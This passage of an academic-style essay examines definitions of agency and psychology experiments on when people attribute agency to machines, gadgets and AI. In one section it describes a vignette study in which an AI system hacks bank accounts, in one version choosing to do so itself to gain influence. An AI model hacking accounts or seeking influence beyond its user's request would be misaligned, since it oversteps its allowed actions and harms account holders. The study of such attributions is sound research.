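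This definition counts some things as agents that the two-part account excludes, and vice versa. A bacterium would still be an agent even if a biologist understood every reaction in it and could steer it with drops of sugar. A chess engine would not be an agent for any observer, however opaque or strong it was, because its designers set its standard of success and winning does nothing to keep it running. The definition does keep a form of effectiveness, and it also supplies the ordering of outcomes, which the two-part account leaves open.

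That ordering fits bacteria better than people. Someone on hunger strike deliberately acts against their metabolic needs. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that life isn't the only self-sustaining network, since habits, patterns of brain activity and social roles may also sustain themselves and have their own norms. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still understands agency as organised autonomy, from the simplest cells to human beings. The reply preserves the definition but makes it harder to test, because it is much harder to check whether a conviction depends on a habit than whether a membrane depends on a reaction.

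Barandiaran and colleagues also argue against bringing in an observer at all. If an observer has to distinguish the agent from its surroundings, then the observer is another agent, who needs a further observer to distinguish them, and so on without end. This argument is weakened by the fact that an observer needs information but need not be an agent. A computer can compare agent and device descriptions of a triangle without anyone first deciding whether the computer is an agent. The argument is stronger against someone who wants to explain how observers first arose. Bacteria were finding food long before anyone could watch them, so a defender of the two-part account has to appeal to what an observer would have seen.

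The definition still requires some judgement from an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often has to choose whether to treat a system as changing the conditions of an interaction or just taking part in it. Ideally, they write, one could apply a definition to a model with unlabelled variables and find the agent almost automatically, but theirs does not yet allow this.

### Changing what an action leads to

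An experimental procedure comes closer to defining agency without reference to an observer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions affected the world differently. This definition does not require the system to maintain itself.

Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If its goal were to stop the water, no other size would do better. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have flowed past. A plumber who wanted to stop the water would have chosen a bigger plug. The rock's success is an accident, which we can discover only by changing the pipe or imagining it changed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the agent-or-device calculation, which is based only on what a system actually does, may misclassify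 the rock as an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X*, and *U*, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. Each has a *mechanism node*, a second variable that holds the rule producing the first. The mechanism node for *X* holds the slipperiness *p*, the one for *U* holds *q*, and the one for *D* holds the mouse's decision rule. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

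*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

because it can either arrive on the right and find the cheese there, or slip to the left and find it there. An experimenter now intervenes on the mechanism nodes, changing one number at a time.

| *p* | *q* | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

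In the last row the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse should set off left to end up on the right. If the mouse changes its rule when *q* changes, the experimenter draws an arrow from the mechanism node for *U* to the one for *D*, and likewise for *p*. The mouse must be able to learn of each change, for example by playing many rounds under the new conditions, so moving the cheese once without its knowledge would not be a valid test.

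The arrows show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but not which of them it cares about. To find out, the experimenter breaks the link between *X* and *U*, so that the cheese arrives equally often wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter also breaks the link between *D* and *X*, so that the mouse's choice has no effect on anything. A mouse that was acting for results should now ignore *q* as well. If the mouse behaves this way in both cases, *D* is a decision and *U* is the goal.

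The experimenter needs to change *p* and *q* and notice when the mouse's rule changes. The result would be the same if they could also read the mouse's brain, and Dennett's Martians could run the same experiment and reach the same conclusion. This is a serious rival to the two-part account because it explains why a rock differs from a mouse without mentioning anything hidden.

However, the definition excludes some familiar candidates, such as a thermostat on its own. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial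 and error from rewards. The trained program alone is not an agent because its rule for choosing actions is fixed once training ends. The program together with its training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different rule.

The rook-ending program also fails, even when the observer is a beginner who cannot follow its play, because its few rules for choosing moves would stay the same if rooks moved differently. A chess engine that works out its moves from a stated set of game rules might pass if it still played well after someone changed those rules.

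Including the creation process has the odd consequence that an animal with fixed habits, such as a moth that cannot learn to avoid lamps, would not be an agent by itself, although the animal together with natural selection might be. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That may be so, but people who say that a moth is looking for a mate are attributing the goal to the moth rather than to its lineage.

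The definition may also count too many things as agents. Suppose water can leave a lake by either of two channels, and someone dams one of them lower down. The water backs up and leaves by the other. If reaching the sea counts as the goal, the water has changed its route because the old one no longer led there, yet few people would call it an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can produce false positives. They prove that it finds all and only the real decisions under several assumptions, including that nothing except a decision responds to its own consequences in this way. The procedure also counts agents with exactly the same goal, such as a robot and a human who want the same outcome, as one agent.

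### Scoring a goal against a uniform guess

The mouse experiment gives a yes-or-no answer, but a mouse that usually goes for the cheese seems less determined than one that always does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for such differences, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming the system has a given goal than by treating all available actions as equally likely.

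A goal alone doesn't predict anything until the observer also assumes how good the system is at pursuing it. So for each level of success that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that reaches it. This gives a range of models, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing except the goal and the level of success. The score uses whichever model predicts best:

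MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln P(action | model) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *n* is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, E is the average over what the system really does, and the maximum is over the models.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives 80% to going towards the cheese. On average, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is

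0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives each direction a probability of 1/2, and ln(1/2) is −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure depends on how unlikely a mouse's record with the cheese would be by accident, and never getting it is as unlikely as always getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Without that change, the measure captures goal-directedness but not effectiveness.

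Like optimisation power, the score is lower when success is easier, because achieving something that many kinds of behaviour would achieve is weak evidence of trying to achieve it. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When they enlarged the target from one square along an edge to as many as four, even the best possible behaviour scored lower as the target grew.

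An observer with a printout of the mouse's decision rule calculates the same score, 0.19, as one who has only watched the mouse for long enough. In the agent-or-device calculation, a printout lowered the probability of an agent because it gave the observer a better rival prediction. Here the rival prediction is always the uniform guess, which extra knowledge cannot improve. The drawback is that even a very simple machine can score highly. One that just turns towards whichever side smells of cheese also scores 0.69.

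Even the rock can get the maximum score, ln 10 or about 2.3, if an observer treats its size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system operates. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from accidental ones.

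The observer also has to choose which outcomes the goal may be about. The goal "do exactly what you do" would give any system with fixed responses the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about the results of actions. They describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables.

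### Is there a goal there to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system.

Some of their objections are about cases where nothing the system does makes a difference. If there is no cheese on the grid, a mouse searching for it scores zero, like a mouse wandering about. The same happens if the mouse is supposed to want a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. The missing cheese case is a real gap, because a person hunting through the house for keys they left at work is still looking for their keys. An experimenter could close the gap by putting cheese on the grid and seeing what the mouse does. That again means looking at what the system would do as well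 as what it did.

A harder problem is saying exactly what the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to stop another mouse from having it. Experiments such as swapping the cheese for bread can distinguish between some of these possibilities, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of tests will narrow them to a single description. An observer can still be confident that the mouse isn't moving at random while being unsure which goal it has.

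They also add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese and move at the same time, the best move for each depends on the other's decision rule. A mouse heading away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions and soon become infeasible. This is a good reason to distrust scores from simple models when agents interact. But Rajcic and Søgaard themselves ask why something should be absent because a particular model can't measure it.

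Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be found by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the weights don't identify the goal because so many different sets of weights can serve the same one, although they accept that the classifiers might be at fault. The experiment also differs from the mouse example, since a network that sorts points into two groups isn't clearly pursuing a goal.

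### What behaviour cannot settle

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that observers must consider how a system handles information as well as how it behaves. Results can hide an ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. Behaviour can also suggest an ability that isn't there, so if performance is the only evidence for agency, convincing mimicry will count as agency.

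They sort systems into three classes, where *I* is the input, *R* is the response and *ε* is random noise.

- *Class I*: *R* = *αI* + *ε*. The system passes on its input, perhaps scaled up or down, and has no memory. The factor *α* may change over time but not because of the input.
- *Class II*: *R* = *T*[*I*] + *ε*. The system transforms its input by a rule *T*, which may draw on a memory of past inputs but never changes.
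- *Class III*: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, with *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). After each response, the system uses a further rule *G* to revise the rule *T* itself.

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Their simulated example of Class II is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has already received. When they drove it with a regular wave and plotted output against input, it kept tracing the same loop. A version that adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that slowly drifted, which they take as the sign of Class III.

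A hierarchy like this would be useful if it classified systems clearly, but Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same thing, under Class II. Their simulated thermostat also switches on and off by a clock, regardless of its input, which is not how a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

A deeper problem is that the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what the observer counts as the rule and what as memory. Imagine a device that multiplies its input by a number *g*, which starts at 2. After each response, *g* falls by a tenth of that response. If the input is always 1, the responses are 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on. The device is Class III if an observer counts *g* as part of the rule, because the rule then keeps changing, but Class II if an observer counts *g* as part of the device's memory, because the rule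 is then fixed: multiply by *g*, then reduce *g*. The two observers can differ in this way even though both know everything about the device. The same rewriting works for any system with a fixed *G*, so the condition depends on this choice. Barandiaran and colleagues ran into much the same difficulty with asymmetry.

### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices like these are unavoidable and that any verdict about agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about how to describe the system. The paper starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, but separates having a goal from adapting in pursuit of it. It argues that all four resulting properties depend on the frame.

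Individuality depends on where the observer draws the boundary. A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A learning program may or may not include its random number generator. Barandiaran and colleagues partly solve this problem with a definition that gives a reason to prefer one boundary. The stick would last just as well without the person, so the definition excludes it from the individual. The answer is less clear for gut bacteria, which depend on the person and help keep the person alive.

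Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues say this of their own method and illustrate it with a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the readings are correct, the method identifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. Without the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision. If the model has only the blueprint and the thermometer, the thermometer is the goal. The number of agents can also change, as when a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another rates them comes out as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. These results don't contradict each other, because the models include different amounts of detail.

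Whether a system has a goal depends on which goals count, since every system fits some goal. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, and a rock that could be described as aiming to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer therefore needs a principle for excluding trivial goals. This is probably the best supported of the four claims, because it rests on established results about inferring goals from behaviour.

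Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. A program with a fixed response to each situation adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts. The device that keeps reducing *g* is a similar case.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that an observer could choose differently, not that every choice is equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible guide.

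Kagan and colleagues reject defining agency relative to an observer because it would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. But a property can be relative to a frame without being subjective. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the seats and 105 km/h relative to the platform. Everyone who measures from the platform gets 105 km/h, whether or not they know how the engine works.

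The two-part account requires more than this kind of relativity. On that account, two observers who use the same boundary, variables and idea of a goal can still correctly disagree about whether something is an agent, because one of them can follow its workings and override them and the other cannot. The argument for reference frames does not imply this. If two experimenters choose the same variables for the mouse on the ice, they should draw the same arrows even if only one of them has a complete map of its brain.

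An observer's knowledge can affect the verdict only through the principle for deciding which goals count. If a goal counts only when it helps a particular observer predict the system, the verdict can change when that observer gets a printout, as it did for the triangle. But a frame can just as well use the principle of Kenton and colleagues, for whom a goal counts if the system would act differently when its actions no longer served that goal. To get from frames to the two-part account, a defender would have to show that usefulness to an observer is the right principle, not just an available one. That would still not support the part about control, since none of the four commitments concerns what an observer can override.

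## Do people see more agency in what they cannot predict or explain?

Even if the mouse's goal is a fact about the mouse, people have to guess it from what they can see. If the psychological claim is right, they are more likely to judge that something is an agent when it succeeds and they can't tell how.

Experiments can test two predictions separately. If a system becomes more effective while its workings stay equally obscure, people should see more agency in it. They should also see more agency in it if it becomes harder to understand or override while staying equally effective.

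Experimenters ask people whether something has intentions or a mind of its own, or to what extent it caused some harm, but rarely ask directly whether it is an agent. With infants, they measure how long the child looks at a screen. Someone can think that a robot caused an accident without thinking that it has a mind, so these results do not all concern the same judgement.

### Moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a box with a door that opened and shut. Heider and Simmel asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

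Heider and Simmel's film shows that moving shapes are enough to make people see agents, but not which feature of the film causes this. The shapes seem to get what they want, and viewers also can't predict what they will do next. Heider and Simmel made no version in which viewers could predict every movement.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested something closer to effectiveness. One-year-olds watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a block to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the block. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump over empty space than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. They seemed to expect the circle to take the shortest path.

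A second group of infants saw the small circle make the same jump, but the block had never been in its way. These infants showed no such preference. Both groups had seen the jump end in the same place, and neither could see what drove the circle, but only the first group had seen a jump that was an efficient way of getting there. Seeing the small circle reach the large one was therefore not enough for the infants, who also needed to see it get there efficiently.

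Infants don't see a goal in everything that reliably reaches an object. Amanda Woodward (1998) showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place. They did not respond this way to a rod that had reached its toy just as reliably. But *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (Csibra, 2008) found that even a plain box can seem to infants to have a goal if it varies its route to get round an obstacle. This fits the difference between a dog that goes round a fence and a stone that stops on a shelf, since only the dog changes its route.

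The infant studies give good support to the claim about effectiveness but none to the claim about limited visibility, because they did not vary how much the infants could see or understand of what moved the shapes. Seeing a goal also made the circle more predictable to the infants, because they then knew which path to expect once the block was gone.

### Unpredictable gadgets

Heider later wrote that his film, taken as mere movement, is "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and that motives give it a structure. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues quote this remark in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010) to support a theory of why people treat things as having minds. According to the theory, set out in *On seeing human* (2007), people do this because knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, because they want company, and because they want to understand and predict what is around them. If the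 last reason matters, people should attribute more of a mind to whatever they find hard to predict.

In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Half read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. The others read that it would do one or the other. The other gadgets also came in a predictable and an unpredictable version. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the unpredictable gadgets 2.02 on average for having a mind, intentions, emotions and the like, and the predictable ones 1.69.

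The descriptions changed perceived control at least as much as predictability. People thought they could control the predictable gadgets much better (5.11 against 2.85), so either difference may have produced the result. The two-part account accepts either explanation. A bigger problem for the account is that people rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient (3.34 against 4.11), even though those gadgets seemed to them to have more of a mind.

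In another experiment, at a museum in Chicago, 55 visitors each typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers came in random order whatever the visitor asked, so the system could not succeed at anything. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated Asimo's human-like mental qualities at 1.87 when half its answers were yes, 1.57 when eight out of ten were yes, and 1.26 when eight out of ten were no. Only the difference between 1.87 and 1.26 was statistically significant. The version that answered yes half the time resembles the heater that tosses a coin, yet people credited it with at least as much of a mind as the other two.

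The effect is real in these samples, but average ratings were low even for unpredictable gadgets. When 23 people rated much the same gadgets in a brain scanner, they gave unpredictable ones an average of 2.73 and predictable ones 1.58, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the 23 gave every gadget the lowest rating. The scans showed more activity for unpredictable gadgets in part of the prefrontal cortex that people use when thinking about other minds. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that people meant "a mind of its own" as more than a figure of speech. The same region also responds to rewards and prediction errors, so the scans are suggestive evidence at best.

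To check whether people simply associate unpredictability with humans, Waytz and colleagues asked 39 others which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. In a further experiment, 63 people watched the same videos of a household robot, which were cut off before the robot finished each action. Some had to predict what it would do next, for a dollar per correct answer, while the rest just watched. Those who had to predict rated the robot 2.20 out of 7 for having a mind, against 1.65 for the others.

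This is the best evidence in the series that the judgement depends partly on the observer. But the two groups saw equally little of the robot's workings and differed in how much they needed to predict it. This difference fits Dennett's view of the intentional stance as a tool that people use when they need it. The result is weaker evidence for the two-part account, which does not include what the observer wants.

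Thinking of a thing as a person also makes people feel they understand it. Waytz and colleagues had 42 people watch videos of a puppy, a robot, a real Clocky and some moving shapes. They asked each person to treat two of these as human-like and to describe the other two objectively. People felt they understood and could predict the two they treated as human-like better than the others, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nobody checked whether their predictions were accurate, so the experiment is evidence only about their confidence.

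### Separating success from predictability

A direct test of the two-part account has to vary how effective a system is independently of how well the observer understands it. *Do as I say* (Mubin and Bartneck, 2015) reports a small experiment that comes closest to this. Participants used voice commands to steer a Lego robot around a room and get it to shoot balls at a target. A hidden operator controlled the robot and made it behave in one of four ways.

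| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful** | Obeys every command | Gets three commands in ten wrong, but corrects itself at once |
| **Unsuccessful** | Always turns the wrong way on one particular command | Gets three commands in ten wrong and does not correct itself |

The two-part account predicts that the robot in the top right will stand out, but the study did not detect this. The unpredictable robots seemed somewhat more human-like than the predictable ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Whether the robot succeeded had no detectable effect on how human-like or intelligent it seemed.

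Mubin and Bartneck analysed only 23 people, five or six for each kind of robot, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence against one. They estimated that the study had a 44% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they saw. Success also meant obeying the player, who supplied the aim, as the operator of a remote-controlled digger does. A robot that carries out orders perfectly may seem more like a tool for that reason. The experiment varied whether players could predict the robot's actions, but not whether they understood its mechanism, because no player saw how any of the robots worked.

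The rook-ending program would make a cleaner test. Half the players could face the sound version and half a version that often throws away the win. Half of each group could study the printout until they could predict every reply. If the account is right, the sound version should seem most like an agent to the players without a printout, and the printout should make less difference to those facing the bad version. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

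Evidence since 2010 that unpredictability alone makes people see more agency is mixed. Mubin and Bartneck cite an earlier robot experiment that also found the effect, though its participants saw only a picture and some text. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) had 54 people move their heads either in time with a robot or out of time with it. If unpredictability makes a robot seem autonomous, people should have attributed more of a mind to the robot that moved out of time. But neither their questionnaire answers nor the amount of money they offered the robot in a sharing game differed between the two conditions. Heijnen and colleagues say their design may have been at fault. Participants may also have had little interest in predicting random head movements.

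The theory's claim about loneliness has held up less well. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study that linked loneliness to seeing minds in gadgets and pets, and found insufficient evidence for the link. They didn't test the claim about unpredictability, but the original studies of both claims came from overlapping teams and used similarly small samples, which is a reason to repeat the gadget experiments on unpredictability with a large sample too.

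### Rustles in the bushes

Justin Barrett, a psychologist of religion, proposed in 2000 that people have a "hyperactive agent detection device", an evolved tendency to take ambiguous events for the work of an agent. The argument rests on the costs of two kinds of mistake. Suppose that running from a harmless rustle costs 1 unit and ignoring a predator costs 1,000. If *p* is the probability of a predator, running is the better bet whenever

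1,000 × *p* > 1 − *p*

which is true for any *p* above about one in a thousand. Nearly all the alarms will be false, and the animal will still be right to run.

The calculation is sound, but it only concerns when an animal should run. An animal could bolt at every rustle without mistaking the wind for a wolf, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds without believing there is a fire. Barrett's theory still needs evidence about perception to support the claim that people *see* agents too readily.

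The evidence so far for a hypersensitive agency detection device is discouraging. If the device exists to protect people from predators, fear should set it off. In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tried to frighten people with pictures, music and virtual reality. The frightened people did not falsely detect more human figures or voices, or read more intention into moving shapes.

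Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019), in *Agency detection in predictive minds*, sent people into a virtual forest to look for other beings. Those who expected a high chance of meeting someone made many more false detections than those who expected a low one. Making the forest harder to see into also increased false detections, but much less than expectation did. This fits the example of the walker who is caught in a squall but doesn't suspect that a god caused it.

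These experiments concern detecting someone who might be hidden nearby, not judging whether something visible is an agent. They are still evidence against explaining the gadget results by a general tendency to see agents whenever people lack information.

### Who chose the means

Barrett also studied control in a 2003 experiment with Amanda Johnson, which Waytz and colleagues describe. Some people could control a set of moving marbles and others could not. Those without control used more words that implied intention when they talked about the marbles. Waytz and colleagues object that these people may just have said more overall, since the experiment counted only words that implied intention.

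Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied control more carefully in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system takes money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user told the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack. In the third, the system itself decided to get money, as a way of gaining influence. The hacking worked in all three versions, so the system was equally effective in each. People rated the system and the user from 0 to 100.

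| Who chose the goal and the means | System: cause | User: cause | System: blame | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, system the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| System chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Ratings of the system's agency rose when it chose the means, and did not rise further when it also chose the goal. The two-part account predicts this, because it concerns control over the intermediate steps, regardless of where the goal came from. Many philosophers would have expected a further rise, since they think setting one's own goals is what makes something an agent.

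There are two reasons for caution. First, ordering a crime is worse than asking for money, so some of the change in the ratings may reflect the user's guilt. Second, the user in the story lost control of the steps, but readers gave the ratings. The readers controlled nothing in any version and learned from the story what the system did and why, so what they could see and control did not change. The study shows that readers care how much freedom a system has from its user, which someone who thinks agency does not depend on an observer could accept.

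When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a person obeyed an AI system's orders to hack the accounts, readers still held the person more responsible (rating the person 83 as a cause and the system 57). Following detailed orders reduced the system's share much more than the person's. Readers probably assumed that the person could have refused. They may therefore have judged responsibility by whether the one carrying out the orders could depart from them, rather than by how detailed the orders were.

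They also found that when the story divided the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the language model received an average causal rating of 68.7 and the tool 78.4, compared with 79.5 for the undivided system. The drop from 79.5 to 68.7 does not show that seeing the parts makes the whole seem less of an agent, because the lower rating is for the language model alone.

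### Learning how a system works

If hidden workings make people see agency, explaining those workings should make them see less, as the AI effect suggests for intelligence. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of computing. Some watched a five-minute video about how language models generate text. Others watched a video that presented the models either as tools or as companions, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

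The video about the mechanism did not lower the ratings. Only the companion video changed them, and it raised them. A second study of 604 people nine months later gave the same result. The mechanism video did make people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, so they had learned something from it, but it did not change their view of what the models are.

This is the most direct evidence against the psychological claim, but it isn't decisive. Five minutes of viewing doesn't enable anyone to predict what a language model will write, so the viewers were hardly any closer to the position of someone who has mastered the rook-ending program. *Seeing Minds in Others*, an article on robots, describes people as explaining behaviour by intentions when they are uncertain and have no better explanation. A general account of how models learn from data may not explain a particular reply any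 better than intentions do.

Some explanations make a system seem more like a person. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes an experiment in which explanations of an AI's behaviour led both computer science students and laypeople to attribute human-like mental powers to it. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that the same thing happens when chatbots display their "reasoning", the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering" resemble a person thinking, although the text may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites one by Kang and colleagues,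 in which a system seemed more conscious when its text included reflection on its own thinking.

A defender of the two-part account can say that these explanations give reasons, not mechanisms. "I moved the knight to protect the queen" describes a chess program's goal but reveals nothing about its code. That defence seems right, but it means that "explaining a system" covers two things with opposite effects on how much agency people see, and we will learn little from an experiment that mixes them.

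Surveys of people's existing knowledge have had mixed results. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. Differences in how capable they thought AI was did not explain this. People who knew less were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to need human qualities. The link between knowing less and wanting to use AI was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need those qualities. Awe at an unexplained success is close to what the two-part account describes, but people can want to use a thing without thinking it is an agent.

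*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which most of a representative American sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. If using a chatbot makes it more familiar and predictable, this result counts against the claim that people see more agency in what they cannot predict or explain. But people who already thought ChatGPT was conscious may have chosen to use it more, and using a chatbot every day does not teach people how it works.

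### Carvings and broken machines

The British anthropologist Alfred Gell thought that even an object that does nothing can have power over people who cannot explain how it was made. In *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* (1992), he discusses the carved prow boards on canoes from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. The islanders sail these canoes to exchange shell valuables with partners overseas, and the boards are supposed to dazzle the partners into giving up better shells than they meant to. Gell argued that the carving affects the partners because they cannot see how anyone could have made it, so they credit the carver with magical powers that might also influence the exchange.

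In *Art and Agency* (1998), Alfred Gell describes looking at Vermeer's painting *The Lacemaker*. He could imagine making the painter's movements up to a point, but then he lost track of how the paint had become that picture. He called this being captivated.

The prow-board gets results, at least by reputation, and the people it affects cannot reconstruct how it was made. But the process they can't follow is the carving, which is over by the time they see the board, rather than anything the board itself does. Gell accordingly treated artworks as secondary agents, through which a person's agency reaches other people. On that reading, the carver is the agent whose methods are hidden. The account also predicts that a fellow carver will feel the board's power less, but Gell did not set out to compare viewers in this way. He worked from other anthropologists' fieldwork and his own reactions.

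Bruno Latour's distinction between intermediaries and mediators is close to the observer's half of the account. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he calls something an intermediary if knowing its input is enough to predict its output. The input to a mediator never predicts its output well, so anyone explaining what happened has to take the mediator itself into account. A working computer is an intermediary, however complicated it is inside, but it can become a mediator when it breaks down. A conversation is usually full of mediators, though a panel of experts can be so predictable that it becomes an intermediary.

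Most people don't know what goes on inside a working computer, but they know what will happen when they press a key. For Latour, as for Demski, agency depends on people's failure to predict behaviour rather than their failure to explain it. Unlike Demski, Latour doesn't require the behaviour to be effective, and his computer starts to count as an agent in its own right when it stops working.

Everyday experience supports Latour here. Haslam (2023) remarks that people may not think of a key as having a mind while it turns smoothly, but may treat it as a stubborn opponent when it does not. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of people scolded their computers and 73% swore at them. In their own surveys of students, the more often a computer went wrong, the more it seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or its own beliefs and desires (0.34 among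 63 others).

The two-part account implies that a computer that keeps crashing should seem less of an agent, because it achieves less. A defender could reply that its owner sees it as effective at causing trouble, since it seems to crash whenever a deadline is near, like the tornado that keeps reaching the person who runs from it. Experiments by Carey Morewedge, one of Waytz's co-authors, lend this some support, because participants were more likely to see an intentional agent behind bad events, as well as behind unexpected ones. But they may have been looking for somebody to blame. A test would have to compare a machine that fails at the worst moments with one that fails just as often when it doesn't matter.

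## Does the account fit decision theory and game theory, where the agent's rule is written down?

People's impressions of gadgets and chatbots are hard to interpret because nobody can be sure what each person knew about the thing they were judging. Decision theory avoids this problem by putting everything on the page. The textbook agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. It also has a probability for each state the world might be in, and a rule for choosing. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

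EU(action) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the action in that state)

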